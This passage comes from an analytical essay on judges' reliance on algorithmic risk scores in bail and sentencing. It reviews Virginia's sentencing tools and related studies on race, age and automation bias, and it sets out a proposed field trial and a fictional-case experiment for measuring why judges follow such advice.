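Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the less compliant judges followed the tool more often, courts could release more people and reduce racial disparities without harming public safety. Their results are encouraging, but they come from comparing judges with each other, not decisions made with and without advice. A lenient judge's decisions will match most recommendations to release even if she never reads them. The findings are therefore better evidence that leniency was safe in these courts than that the tool made any judge lenient. Pressing a strict judge to comply would have the same result only if the extra people she released posed about as little risk as those her lenient colleagues already release.

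Many judges in the study penalised criminal history and the grade of the charge more heavily than the tool did, which may partly explain why they departed from its advice. A judge's area, age and previous occupation helped predict how often she followed the tool, but half of the variation between judges remained unexplained. Differences between areas could reflect local court habits, different voters or different defendants.

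Courts could make the duty to explain depend on why a judge overrides the tool's recommendation. A judge who relies on a fact the tool lacks might only have to name it, while one who gives the defendant's record more weight than the tool does might have to say why. Judges would then face the most pressure to follow the tool when they are least likely to be acting on information it lacks. This approach makes more sense for bail than for sentencing, where risk is not the judge's only concern.

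Leaving compliance entirely to judges also has risks. Pruss reports that judges in Kentucky ignored lenient bail recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and that racial disparities in release grew. Anwar and colleagues' finding suggests that such gaps might shrink if judges complied more evenly, but a rule would achieve this only if judges applied it equally to everyone.

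### A duty to guard against automation bias

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI that influences judicial deliberation as high-risk, as *Artificial intelligence and real decisions* notes. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and to disregard or override that output.

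These duties do not yet apply. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for AI used in areas such as the courts (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, because a judge who knows about it can still follow a recommendation to avoid another hour of paperwork. Article 14 gives her the ability to override the recommendation, but that is of little use if her superiors count overrides against her. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give human overseers the necessary training, authority and support. A court could reasonably treat that requirement as a reason to stop penalising justified overrides, although the Act does not say so explicitly.

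### Why public acceptance cannot show that review is real

Experiments suggest that the public would not object if judges merely approved an algorithm's decisions. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered decisions by an algorithm alone less fair than decisions by a human. This gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision, even if the review was minimal. Among Black liberals, however, adding a reviewer closed only part of the gap.

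According to the abstract of an earlier version of the research (Tinbergen Institute, 2025), some participants read that the judge had reviewed the case thoroughly and others that the review had been brief. If people find both about equally fair, a court cannot use fairness ratings to tell whether judges are studying the file or barely looking at it.

Participants in the experiment learned how much effort the judge had made, whereas a defendant's family usually sees only that a judge announced the sentence. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process seem legitimate. A court could win public confidence by adding a reviewer who approves everything, and would then be under less pressure to change the rules that discourage reviewers from overriding the algorithm.

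## Virginia's sentencing risk scores tested against each explanation

The fullest evidence on how judges use risk scores at sentencing comes from Virginia. Its courts adopted two scores in the early 2000s and kept detailed records of every felony sentence. The records show that judges responded to the scores, mostly in the first two years, but kept pursuing aims that the scores did not reflect.

### One score to shorten sentences and one to lengthen them

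In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, it also set a goal of keeping a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes the risk score that the state's sentencing commission built to choose those offenders. Courts across the state began using it in July 2002 for people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud. It covered only those who had no violent convictions and for whom the sentencing guidelines would otherwise recommend jail or prison. Unlike COMPAS, the tool is public, as *Assessing Risk* notes.

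The tool adds up points for the offence, age, gender, employment, marital status and criminal record. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while five or more earlier periods in jail or prison as an adult add only 9. A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the worksheet and, if the total is below a cutoff, ticks a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet. The alternative, called diversion, is probation instead of jail, or probation or a short jail term instead of prison. The judge sees the box directly under the guidelines' recommended range but has to turn the pages to find the score.

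Judges must justify in writing any sentence outside the recommended range. If the box recommending diversion is ticked, diversion is also an approved option, so the judge can accept or reject that recommendation without giving reasons.

The second tool, which courts adopted in July 2001, covers rape and sexual assault and was meant to allow longer sentences. It has three cutoffs, and scoring above them raises the top of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300%. If the range was 5 to 10 years, a judge could sentence someone above the highest cutoff to up to 40 years without having to explain why.

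### Comparing people on either side of a cutoff

Judges would probably treat low-risk people more leniently even without a tool, so comparing everyone with a ticked box to everyone without one would exaggerate the tool's influence. Regression discontinuity avoids this by comparing people just below the cutoff with people just above it, who are almost the same except for the box. Researchers plot sentences against scores, fit one line to the people below the cutoff and another to those above it, and measure the gap between the lines at the cutoff.

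In their 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac found that nonviolent offenders whose risk scores barely qualified them for a diversion recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The online appendix to the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2023), gives a similar estimate for sentence length with a wider margin of error. Sentences there were 1.75 months shorter, compared with an average of 10.7 months, and the true difference is probably between 0.2 and 3.3 months.

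The method would fail if officials lowered the scores of defendants they favored to get them under the cutoff. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign of this, since age, race, criminal record and recommended sentence did not change suddenly at the cutoff.

Risk doesn't change suddenly at the cutoff either. In the working paper, even the highest-scoring tenth of offenders who avoided incarceration reoffended only about 14 percentage points more often than the lowest-scoring tenth, so a point or two on the score can hardly change the risk. The jump in sentences is therefore a response to the label rather than to any real difference between the people on either side. A judge who looked up the score and weighed it as evidence would treat people just above and just below the cutoff almost the same.

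But a judge who looks only at the cover sheet may still be trying to learn from it. She knows that people with a ticked box are less risky on average, but she can't tell that this defendant barely qualified. Her mistake is relying on the summary when the score is a few pages away. The jump could also come from inattention, trust in the tool, a wish for protection from blame, or the paperwork, since judges must give a written reason for diverting someone just outside the recommendation but not someone just inside it.

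Anchoring is a poor explanation for the nonviolent tool, because the cover sheet shows the same range of months on both sides of the cutoff. Anchoring is more plausible for sex offences, where the label raises the top of the range. According to the working paper, sex offenders just above the first cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below it, and their sentences were 34% longer.

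Judges still often departed from the advice. They diverted only 44% of the people the tool recommended for diversion in the working paper's data, and 42% in *Judging Risk*, which also found extremely wide variation between judges. Some of these departures may reflect a shortage of options such as treatment programmes rather than judges' opinion of the tool, since a strong majority of the judges surveyed for *Judging Risk* said they lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment.

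The tool may also have influenced sentences through prosecutors. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and both sides could see the worksheet while they negotiated. If a prosecutor offered probation because of a ticked box and the judge approved the deal, the records would look the same as if the judge had followed the tool herself.

### The same amount of jail for different people

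The jump at the cutoff doesn't show whether the tool made sentencing more lenient overall, because judges may have become more lenient toward people with a ticked box, harsher on people without one, or both.

To find out, Stevenson and Doleac used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect of the tool = change among eligible defendants − change among ineligible defendants

The tool's estimated effect is the change in the share of eligible defendants going to jail, minus the change among people the tool did not cover, such as those convicted of assault. For example, if the share rose from 60% to 63% among eligible defendants and also rose by 3 points in the other group, the estimate is zero and something else probably caused the rise. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which is more believable because they had followed similar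 trends beforehand.

The tool had almost no net effect on how often judges incarcerated offenders or for how long. Across the 64,675 cases in the appendix, sentenced between July 2000 and June 2004, the incarceration rate rose by 1.0 percentage point (standard error 0.8) and the average sentence by 0.2 months (standard error 0.2). Both changes could easily be due to chance. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* also shows little change in a simple count, with the share of eligible offenders whom judges diverted going from 34% to 33%.

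Within these totals, judges shifted jail time from low-risk defendants to high-risk ones. The relationship between predicted risk and sentence length became about 24% stronger, according to the appendix. Judges seem to have read an unticked box as a warning, although the commission meant the box only to encourage leniency when ticked.

There is no sign that locking up riskier people reduced crime, as it should have. The share of offenders convicted of a new felony within three years of sentencing rose by 0.8 percentage points (standard error 0.5). The working paper had reported a statistically significant rise of about 1 point. When Stevenson and Doleac counted the three years from release, the rise was 1.6 points (standard error 0.6), which is harder to attribute to chance. In the published article, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that there were no detectable gains in public safety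 or reductions in incarceration.

One reason may be that the tool gave judges little useful information. Its AUC was 0.579, where 0.5 is guessing. Stevenson and Doleac's machine-learning model used more information but reached only 0.591, so the points system's simplicity was not the main problem. People convicted of nonviolent felonies are fairly similar to one another, and it is hard to predict which of them will reoffend.

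The tool's influence also faded. In the working paper, the jump at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, shrank by the third, and was usually too small to distinguish from zero after that. The share of low-risk people whom judges diverted fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by the late 2010s. Judges may have found the tool unhelpful, which would be reasonable given its AUC of 0.579. Or they may have considered it only while it was new and their training was recent. In either case, estimates from the first two years measure the tool's influence at its strongest.

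### Shorter sentences for rape

The sex-offence tool only authorised longer sentences, yet after courts adopted it, the incarceration rate for people convicted of rape fell by 5 percentage points and their sentences became about 24% shorter, according to the working paper. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores, but their leniency to people with low scores more than offset this.

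Stevenson and Doleac report in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2023) that sentences for sexual assault went up. That difference is easier to explain, because the change in the guidelines also raised the bottom of the recommended range for sexual assault but not for rape, which made it harder for judges to be lenient in sexual assault cases.

Stevenson and Doleac think the tool protected judges from blame for lenient sentences. A judge who is lenient to a rapist takes a large political risk, and several judges told them that a low score would help defend such a decision if the man reoffended. They call this the Willie Horton hypothesis, after a prisoner whose crimes featured in attack advertisements during the 1988 presidential election. It resembles Albright's explanation of Kentucky's bail decisions, except that in Virginia nobody had recommended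 leniency, and the absence of a warning seems to have given judges enough protection.

The other possibility is that judges learned that rapists were less dangerous than they had thought. Stevenson and Doleac doubt this because the score only ranks offenders against each other and gives no probability of reoffending. Their objection is strong but not decisive, since a judge could easily misread "below the cutoff" as "safe". Judges would give the same sentences under either explanation. Their own remarks favour the first explanation, but they describe how judges in general behave under pressure, and nobody measured how much blame any of these judges expected.

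### Leniency for the young

Being young counts toward jail in the nonviolent tool's score, although judges have long considered youth a reason for mercy. According to the appendix, people under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than older people with the same risk score, recommended sentence and judge. Women's sentences were about 12% shorter and unemployed people's about 7% shorter, although being unemployed raises the score.

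These judges weren't using private information, because age is on the worksheet. They also don't seem to have been correcting the tool's forecasts. In the working paper, Stevenson and Doleac built their own risk model and checked whether judges were diverting people it rated as safer than the official score did. They found no sign of this. The judges apparently accepted that young people reoffend more but still spared many of them prison, seeing them as less to blame or more easily damaged by it. This is an example of the omitted-payoff problem, since a study that looked only at risk would treat the judges' leniency as a mistake.

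The tool still made things worse for the young. After courts adopted it, people under 23 became about 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older people. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the diversion recommendations, using four versions of full compliance. The first two change only the sentences of low-risk people. The others also give everyone above the cutoff the average sentence for people with the same score and recommended range. These are the changes in the chance of incarceration, in percentage points:

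| | All eligible defendants | Under 23, relative to older | Black, relative to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | +1.0 | About +4 | No clear change |
| No jail for anyone at low risk | −19.3 | +12.1 | +3.4 |
| Same, but 12 months in jail where the guidelines say prison | −7.3 | +7.6 | −0.2 |
| No jail at low risk, average sentence for the rest | −7.3 | +15.8 | +1.2 |
| 12-month version, average sentence for the rest | +4.7 | +11.4 | −2.3 |

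The last two rows probably overstate incarceration. An average sentence is nearly always above zero, so the simulation jails almost everyone above the cutoff, including people whom real judges would have diverted. The first two rows are a better guide, and they suggest that full compliance would have kept many more people out of jail, with most of the benefit going to older offenders. By using their discretion, judges prevented between about half and two-thirds of the harm to young offenders, but also most of the reduction in jailing that the tool was supposed to achieve.

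Full compliance might not have made the public safer, either. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that the published study found drawbacks, including a small increase in reoffending. People who would otherwise be in jail sometimes commit crimes, even if they are low-risk.

### Race in the courts that used the tool most

Judges also departed from the tool in ways that are much harder to defend. Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than other defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge. The racial gap was about as large before Virginia adopted the tool, so the tool doesn't seem to have caused it statewide. The estimates don't rule out a moderate increase, however.

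The working paper found a different pattern among the judges whose sentences jumped most at the cutoff. In their courts, Black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants' after the tool arrived, and their sentences became about 17% longer. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more often lenient with white defendants who had high scores.

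This result is tentative. Each judge's jump is estimated from few cases, so some of the "most responsive" judges may have qualified by chance, and the rise in incarceration is not statistically significant by the usual standard. These judges may also differ from their colleagues in other ways. Still, the result shows that a court can't assume judges who use a tool more will use it evenly.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, work out when uneven use of a tool widens a gap between groups. Suppose that, among people who would not reoffend, judges working alone would divert 50% of white defendants and 40% of Black defendants. A tool recommends diversion for 60% of each group. If judges follow it only for white defendants, the rates become 60% and 40%, and the gap doubles from 10 points to 20. A tool that recommended diversion for 45%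 of each group would narrow the gap, whichever group's recommendations the judges followed.

Their theorem generalises the example. A tool is guaranteed not to widen the gap, however judges use it, only if it is at least as lenient towards the disadvantaged group as judges already are, no more lenient towards the favoured group, and no more unequal overall. These conditions must hold for every type of defendant, and they can rule out tools that are both even-handed and more accurate than the judges. In the example, the tool could not recommend diversion for more than half of the white defendants, however many of them are safe.

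### Why another Virginia study is more optimistic

Yi-Jen Ho, Walid Jabr and Yining Zhang reached a more favourable conclusion from a study of over 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024), the tool's recommendations made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. Their jail terms were nearly a month shorter on average. Ho, the lead author, concludes that following the recommendations reduces both incarceration and reoffending.

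Ho's findings about jail don't conflict with Stevenson and Doleac's, because the two studies cover different groups of people. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 eligible defendants, half of them low-risk, judges without the tool might divert 200 low-risk defendants and 130 others from jail. With the tool, they might divert 230 and 100. A study of the low-risk defendants would find 30 fewer people in jail, while a study of all 1,000 would find no change. Ho's result measures the effect of a ticked box on the people who got one, so it doesn't show that the tool reduced Virginia's overall use of jail.

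The conclusion about reoffending has a more serious weakness, because sources disagree about one of the rates behind it. Tulane University reports that about 14% of people reoffended when both the tool and the judge favoured an alternative punishment, compared with 25.71% when the tool recommended one but the judge chose incarceration. Kasavaraju's *Sentencing Fairness and Crime Prediction* gives the second figure as 17.32%, citing the researchers' 2023 paper, which would make the gap much smaller.

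Whichever figure is right, judges chose who went into each group. If a judge knows that a man with a low score has just dropped out of drug treatment, she may jail him for that reason, and he may well reoffend afterwards. The people she jailed would then have a higher reoffending rate even if jail had no effect. In that case, the gap would be evidence that her overrides were good, which is nearly the opposite of Ho's conclusion.

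Comparing people near the cutoff avoids this problem because the score, not the judge, determines who gets the box. In the working paper, people just above the cutoff, who were more likely to go to jail, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years. This suggests that jail prevented some crime by confining people. The evidence is not very strong, since the difference in new convictions was not statistically significant, but it does not support the idea that diverting these people reduced reoffending.

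Both studies found that judges treated Black defendants worse. Ho and colleagues report that judges sentenced Black and white defendants about equally on the basis of their risk scores alone, but rejected recommendations for leniency more often when the defendant was Black. Black defendants were 6% less likely to get probation than similar white defendants, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. Stevenson and Doleac tested whether the racial gap had grown since the tool was introduced. A gap that existed before the tool would appear in Ho and colleagues' comparison but not in Stevenson and Doleac's, so judges could have applied the tool unfairly without it making Virginia's sentencing more unequal.

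Ho and colleagues also found that the recommendations narrowed the gap between men and women. If so, the same advice made judges more even-handed about gender but less so about another characteristic.

### How each mechanism fares

| Mechanism | Verdict from Virginia | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from information | Weakened | Sentences jumped at a cutoff where risk did not |
| Inattention | Untested | Nobody recorded what judges read |
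| Anchoring | Weakened for nonviolent offences, untested for sex offences | The nonviolent label did not change the printed range |
| Trust in machines | Untested | No judge saw the same advice from a person |
| Protection from blame | Supported | Rape sentences fell under a tool that authorised only increases |
| Obedience to court rules | Weakened | Influence faded while the rules stayed much the same |
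| Selective use | Supported for race, uncertain for age | Judges turned down leniency more often for Black defendants |

The evidence weakens learning only as an explanation of how judges first responded. Learning fits their later loss of interest quite well, because a careful judge who tried the tool and learned little from it should go back to her own judgment. But judges rarely find out how good a tool is, so it is at least as likely that they simply forgot about it.

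Obedience also fits the evidence poorly, because if judges had diverted people mainly to avoid writing explanations, the jump in diversions should have lasted as long as the requirement to write them, and it didn't. Obedience can't explain the shorter rape sentences either, since nothing in the guidelines had made leniency easier.

In the working paper, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert someone under 23 than an older person with the same score, whether or not the tool had recommended diversion. The recommendation therefore seems to have moved judges about as much for the young as for the old. Judges added a preference for leniency toward the young to whatever the tool recommended, which differs from selective use, where they would follow the advice only when it suited them. Ho's finding on race is closer to selective use, because the gap appeared when judges had a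 recommendation to accept or refuse. Stevenson and Doleac's evidence is less clear. Among defendants the tool recommended for diversion, they found no statistically significant difference in how often judges granted it to Black and white defendants.

Trust in machines is untested partly because Virginia's tool hardly looked like a machine. Judges received its advice as a tick on a paper form from the state's sentencing commission, filled in by a probation officer or prosecutor they might well have known. Some judges were still unimpressed. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, one judge responded to a question about risk assessment with "I also don't go to psychics", and 38% of judges said they relied mainly on their own experience.

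## Designing a study for a sentencing court

A court that wants to know why its judges follow a tool needs two studies. The first is a field trial in which researchers randomly show or withhold the advice in real cases and measure how much it changes sentences. The second is an experiment in which the same judges sentence fictional offenders, so researchers can give wrong advice and alter the facts without hurting anyone. The field trial should come first, because judges who learn that researchers gave them wrong advice may distrust the real tool for months.

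### Part one: a field trial

The tool calculates its advice for every eligible offender, and software stores it with the inputs, the date and the tool's version. The judge then sees the advice for a random half of the offenders. Researchers need the advice for the other half to calculate the baseline agreement rate.

Dane County's bail trial, which assigned advice by odd and even case numbers, was simple to run. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, report that the software blocked printing of advice for odd-numbered cases and that everyone at the hearing could see the case number, so anyone could spot a mistake. The county also used the system for a month before the trial began, which kept most early confusion out of the data.

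A sentencing court should change one feature of that design. It could summarise the defendant's record in every case and add the score and recommendation in only half, which would separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the facts printed with it. Jason Hanson, the court commissioner who heard most of the Dane County cases, told Greiner and colleagues that he looked first at the scores and the history behind them and paid less attention to the recommendation.

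Even when the software hides its advice from the judge, the advice can reach the judge indirectly. A probation officer may mention the score in the presentence report, or a prosecutor may use it to negotiate a plea deal. In those cases, the software should therefore hide the advice from probation officers and prosecutors too. When the judge sees the advice, the defence must also see it, early enough to challenge it. In Dane County, lawyers usually got the printout only minutes before the hearing.

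The main outcome should be whether the sentence matches the recommendation, counted separately for harsh and lenient recommendations. The court should also record sentence lengths, reasons for overrides and later convictions. Later convictions take years to measure. Imai and colleagues describe a plan to assign cases for about 30 months and follow each defendant for two years. A sentencing court may have to wait longer, since people have little chance to reoffend while in prison.

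Withholding advice is fair as long as nobody knows whether the advice improves sentences. An ethics board should review the plan, as Harvard University's did for Dane County. The court should also decide in advance which results would make it keep, change or drop the tool. Dane County planned to start printing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody in January 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). The summary of the trial's final results came four years later.

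### Randomising by case, defendant, judge or court

Randomising by case gives precise results, because each judge sentences some people with advice and others without it, so her general severity cancels out. But a defendant who returns to court might have a visible score in one case and a hidden one in the next, and the judge may remember the earlier score. Greiner and colleagues accepted this risk because case numbers were easy to check. In three later trials elsewhere, they randomised by defendant. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, randomised by household so that families who came back stayed in the same group.

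Randomising by defendant doesn't stop judges from learning how the tool works and applying it in other cases. Randomising by judge, so that each judge either always or never gets the advice, avoids this and is closer to what would happen if the court adopted the tool. But it requires many more judges, and those with the tool may discuss it with those without. Randomising by court makes this less likely, but then a few unusual courts can distort the result.

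The choice also matters because judges may respond differently when more of their cases carry advice. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model a judge who has a default decision in each case. If the tool disagrees with it, she switches with a certain probability, which they call her responsiveness. In one version of the model, she takes advice more seriously as it becomes a routine part of her work:

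responsiveness = baseline + a × share of her earlier cases with advice

Suppose the baseline is 0.1 and a is 0.4. In 30% of cases, the tool recommends jail where the judge would choose probation, and in the rest they agree. If half her cases carry advice, her responsiveness is 0.3, and the advice changes 9% of decisions in the cases where she sees it. If all her cases carry advice, her responsiveness is 0.5, and the advice changes 15% of decisions. A trial that showed advice in a random half of her cases would therefore underestimate the effect of adopting the tool for every case by 6 percentage points.

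In a second version, a judge who sees too many "high risk" warnings starts to ignore them, so a trial that shows her only half the warnings overstates the tool's influence in daily use. In a third, she loses trust when she sees the tool make mistakes. That is less likely at sentencing, because she may not learn for years, if ever, what an offender did next.

Raji and Liu used the Dane County data to simulate several judges who received advice in different shares of their cases. Changing the shares altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The simulations assumed how judges would respond, so they do not show that the real judge behaved this way. Imai and colleagues had tested for influence between cases and found none, but Raji and Liu point out that this test changed only the order of the cases and could not detect a response to the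 overall share with advice.

A reasonable compromise is to randomise by defendant but vary how often each judge sees advice. Half the judges, chosen at random, would see it for 25% of their defendants and the other half for 75%. If the second group responds to the advice much more strongly, the court will know that an ordinary trial would have misjudged the tool. This design needs about a third more cases than one in which every judge sees advice for half their defendants.

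*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) proposes a more ambitious design, the stepped double wedge. Some judges would always have advice, some would never have it, and others would start or stop receiving it at different times. Comparing new users with judges who have never had the tool would show its immediate effect, and comparing long-time users with new ones would show how repeated use changes that effect. Comparing judges who have just lost the tool with those who never had it would show whether using it had weakened their own judgment.

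Few studies can answer these questions, since only 51 of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with how people change as they use a tool. Their own design is hard to run in one court. Even a basic version needs two judges for every time period, or 24 judges for a year of monthly changes. They also simulated people who grow more reliant on a tool as they use it. When earlier use had a strong influence, the design needed at least about 175 decision-makers to estimate the overall effect better than randomising each decision did. When the influence was half as strong, it needed more than 800.

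### How many cases the court needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it is real (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is not. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the sentence matches the recommendation, the number of cases needed in each group is about

n = 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average rate in the two groups and d is the difference to detect. The 15.7 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm rate. If judges match the recommendation about half the time and the court wants to detect a 10-point change, n is 15.7 × 0.25 / 0.01, or roughly 390 cases with advice and 390 without.

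Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many cases. Detecting a shift like Dane County's 5.6 points takes about 1,000 cases per group, slightly more than Ben-Michael and colleagues had. Courts should also plan for fewer cases than they expect. Dane County's earlier records suggested 3,000 to 3,400 hearings a year, but only about 2,200 in the first year were eligible, so the county extended the trial by six months.

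If the court assigns whole judges to one group or the other, it must allow for the fact that decisions by the same judge resemble each other. A hundred sentences from one strict judge say much less about judges in general than a hundred sentences from a hundred judges. The correction is to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of cases per judge and ρ is the share of the variation in decisions that comes from differences between judges. With 50 cases each and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45. The 390 cases per group become about 1,350, which means 27 judges with the tool and 27 without.

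Running the trial longer won't fully make up for having too few judges. Even with 200 cases per judge, the court would need 22 judges per group, and no number of cases would bring that below 20. If each judge has cases in both groups, her severity cancels out and the full correction is unnecessary. The researchers must still allow for differences in how judges respond to the advice.

Many of the most interesting questions concern a difference between two effects, such as whether advice moves judges more when it recommends jail than when it recommends probation, and answering them takes far more cases. If the recommendations split evenly, each effect is estimated from only half the cases, and the difference between them combines the uncertainty in both. Detecting a 10-point difference between two effects takes about four times as many cases as detecting a single 10-point effect, or 1,570 per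 group instead of 390. Detecting a 5-point difference takes nearly 6,300 per group. Even comparing the 25% and 75% shares would take more than 11,000 cases in all to detect a 6-point difference in the advice's effect, so in most courts the comparison would show only whether the share matters a great deal.

### Why researchers can plant mistakes only in fictional files

If researchers planted a recommendation they knew was too harsh in a real case, someone might spend extra months in prison, and correcting the sentence later would not give that time back. A wrongly lenient recommendation could put a victim at risk. The offender also has no realistic way to refuse to take part. Fictional case files harm nobody, provided the researchers tell the judges afterwards which recommendations were wrong.

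In live cases, the court can study naturally occurring errors. Every few months, staff would recalculate a sample of past recommendations from the original records. If a recommendation the judge saw contained an error, staff would have to tell the defence, even if this spoiled the comparison. The field trial makes these errors especially useful because some will be in advice the judge never saw. Those cases provide a baseline for measuring over-reliance, which the study of child-welfare screeners lacked.

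But natural errors are too rare to replace planted ones. If a tenth of recommendations are wrong, as in Maryland, a trial with 2,000 cases will contain about 200 errors, half of them hidden. That is enough to detect over-reliance of about 20 percentage points but not much less.

A court can also vary the advice between equally defensible recommendations, for example by randomly showing the output of one of two equally accurate versions of its tool. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* used this method with admissions scores because its researchers thought it would be unethical to show a less favourable score deliberately. The random choice could still lengthen someone's sentence, so the court should use this method only where the two recommendations are close, and never where one is prison and the other probation.

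### Part two: sixteen fictional offenders

For the second part, 64 judges from the field trial each sentence 16 fictional robbers over two sittings. Most courts have fewer than 64 judges, so several courts may need to join. Using the same judges lets the researchers check whether those who follow the advice most closely in the fictional cases also do so in court. About 30 real cases per judge would be too few for reliable individual estimates, but the researchers could compare the half of the judges who followed the advice more closely in the fictional cases with the other half.

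The files vary in five ways:

- Four files contain no number. Four contain a meaningless file code, four a probation officer's recommendation and four the tool's. The researchers describe the officer and the tool as having equally good records.
- The number is 36, 48, 72 or 84. A panel of retired judges has agreed that 48 and 72 months are both defensible. Recommendations of 36 and 84 come from visible mistakes in adding up the points, which a judge could find by checking the worksheet.
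- Half the files contain a police letter proving that one of the convictions belongs to another man. The recommendations don't take it into account, and the judges know this.
- In half the files the offender looks unkempt in his photograph, and in the other half he looks neat.
- In half the files the judge enters a provisional sentence before the number appears. In half of those without a number, she also answers twice, to show what a second look does by itself.

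Each judge sees every combination of letter and photograph once with each type of number, and software rotates the other features so that no version goes mainly to lenient judges. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan crossed two features in a similar way in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges’ Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, and would otherwise have missed that a risk score reversed the effect of a defendant's wealth.

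After the last file, the researchers ask the judges which facts the final four files contained. Asking after every file would provide more data, but judges would soon start reading to prepare for the questions.

Testing whether the tool's advice weakens the letter's effect requires the most decisions. If sentences for the same file typically vary by 12 months around their average, detecting a drop in the letter's effect from 12 months to 6 takes about 125 decisions in each of the four combinations of letter or no letter and advice or no advice. Sixty-four judges would provide 128 decisions in each.

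### Deciding in advance what the results would mean

With this many comparisons, researchers could find some support for almost any explanation after seeing the results, so they should publish how they will interpret each possible pattern before the first judge opens a file. "Weight" below means the weight on advice.

| Explanation | Weight on wrong advice | Effect of the letter | Effect of appearance | What sets it apart |
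|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectivity | Much lower than on sound advice | Kept | Reduced | The file code has no pull |
| Deference through inattention or trust in machines | About the same as on sound advice | Reduced | Reduced | Fewer judges notice the letter, or the tool has more weight than the officer |
| Anchoring | About the same as on sound advice | Reduced | Reduced | The file code has a pull, and recommendations have less weight after a first view |
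| Protection from blame | Higher when the advice is too harsh than when it is too lenient | Reduced | Either | Judges notice the letter but act on it less |
| Mixture | Lower than on sound advice, or uneven | Reduced | Either | Signs from more than one row |

The researchers must also define "kept" and "reduced", because a change that is not statistically significant in a small study may still be real. One sensible rule is to call an effect reduced if the 95% interval for the change excludes zero, and kept if the interval rules out a loss of half or more. They should report any other result as unclear. For the same reason, "about the same" weight should mean that the interval rules out judges giving wrong advice as little as half the weight of sound advice.

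Suppose that in part one, with 1,000 cases in each group, seeing the advice raised agreement from 62% to 70%. Agreement rose by 13 points where the tool recommended jail and by 3 points where it recommended probation. Part two then produced these results:

| Measure | Result | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the letter, without and with the tool's advice | 12 and 7 months | −5 (−9 to −1) |
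| Effect of appearance, without and with the tool's advice | 6 and 3 months | −3 (−7 to +1) |
| Weight on the tool's sound and wrong advice | 0.46 and 0.44 | −0.02 (−0.21 to +0.17) |
| Weight on the tool's errors, too lenient and too harsh | 0.29 and 0.58 | +0.29 (+0.08 to +0.50) |
| Weight on the officer and the tool | 0.42 and 0.44 | +0.02 (−0.09 to +0.13) |
| Weight on the tool, without and with a recorded first view | 0.46 and 0.42 | −0.04 (−0.20 to +0.12) |
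| Weight on the file code, compared with zero | 0.04 | +0.04 (−0.04 to +0.12) |

These results suggest that the advice did not make judges more objective. Judges gave wrong recommendations about as much weight as sound ones, and the advice weakened their response to a fact that should have mattered. The effect of appearance fell, but that might be chance. There is little evidence of anchoring, because the file code barely affected anyone and recording a first view made no clear difference. The judges gave an officer with an equally good record almost the same weight as the tool, so they did not treat the tool as special.

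The results fit better with judges protecting themselves from blame. Without a recommendation, the average sentence was 60 months. A mistaken recommendation of 84 months raised the average to 74, while a mistaken recommendation of 36 lowered it only to 53. The field trial showed the same tendency toward harsher sentences.

The memory questions help rule out inattention. Among judges whose final files included the letter, 26 of 32 without advice remembered it, as did 25 of 32 with the tool's advice. If inattention alone had cut the letter's effect from 12 months to 7, only about 15 of the 32 with advice should have remembered it.

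But fear of blame doesn't explain why the lenient mistakes influenced judges at all. Under the rules in the table, the result is a mixture in which protection from blame is the largest identifiable part. Fictional files may understate that part, because no newspaper will report on the sentence. The court could next repeat the experiment, telling half the judges that a committee will read their decisions with their names attached.

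### How the study can go wrong

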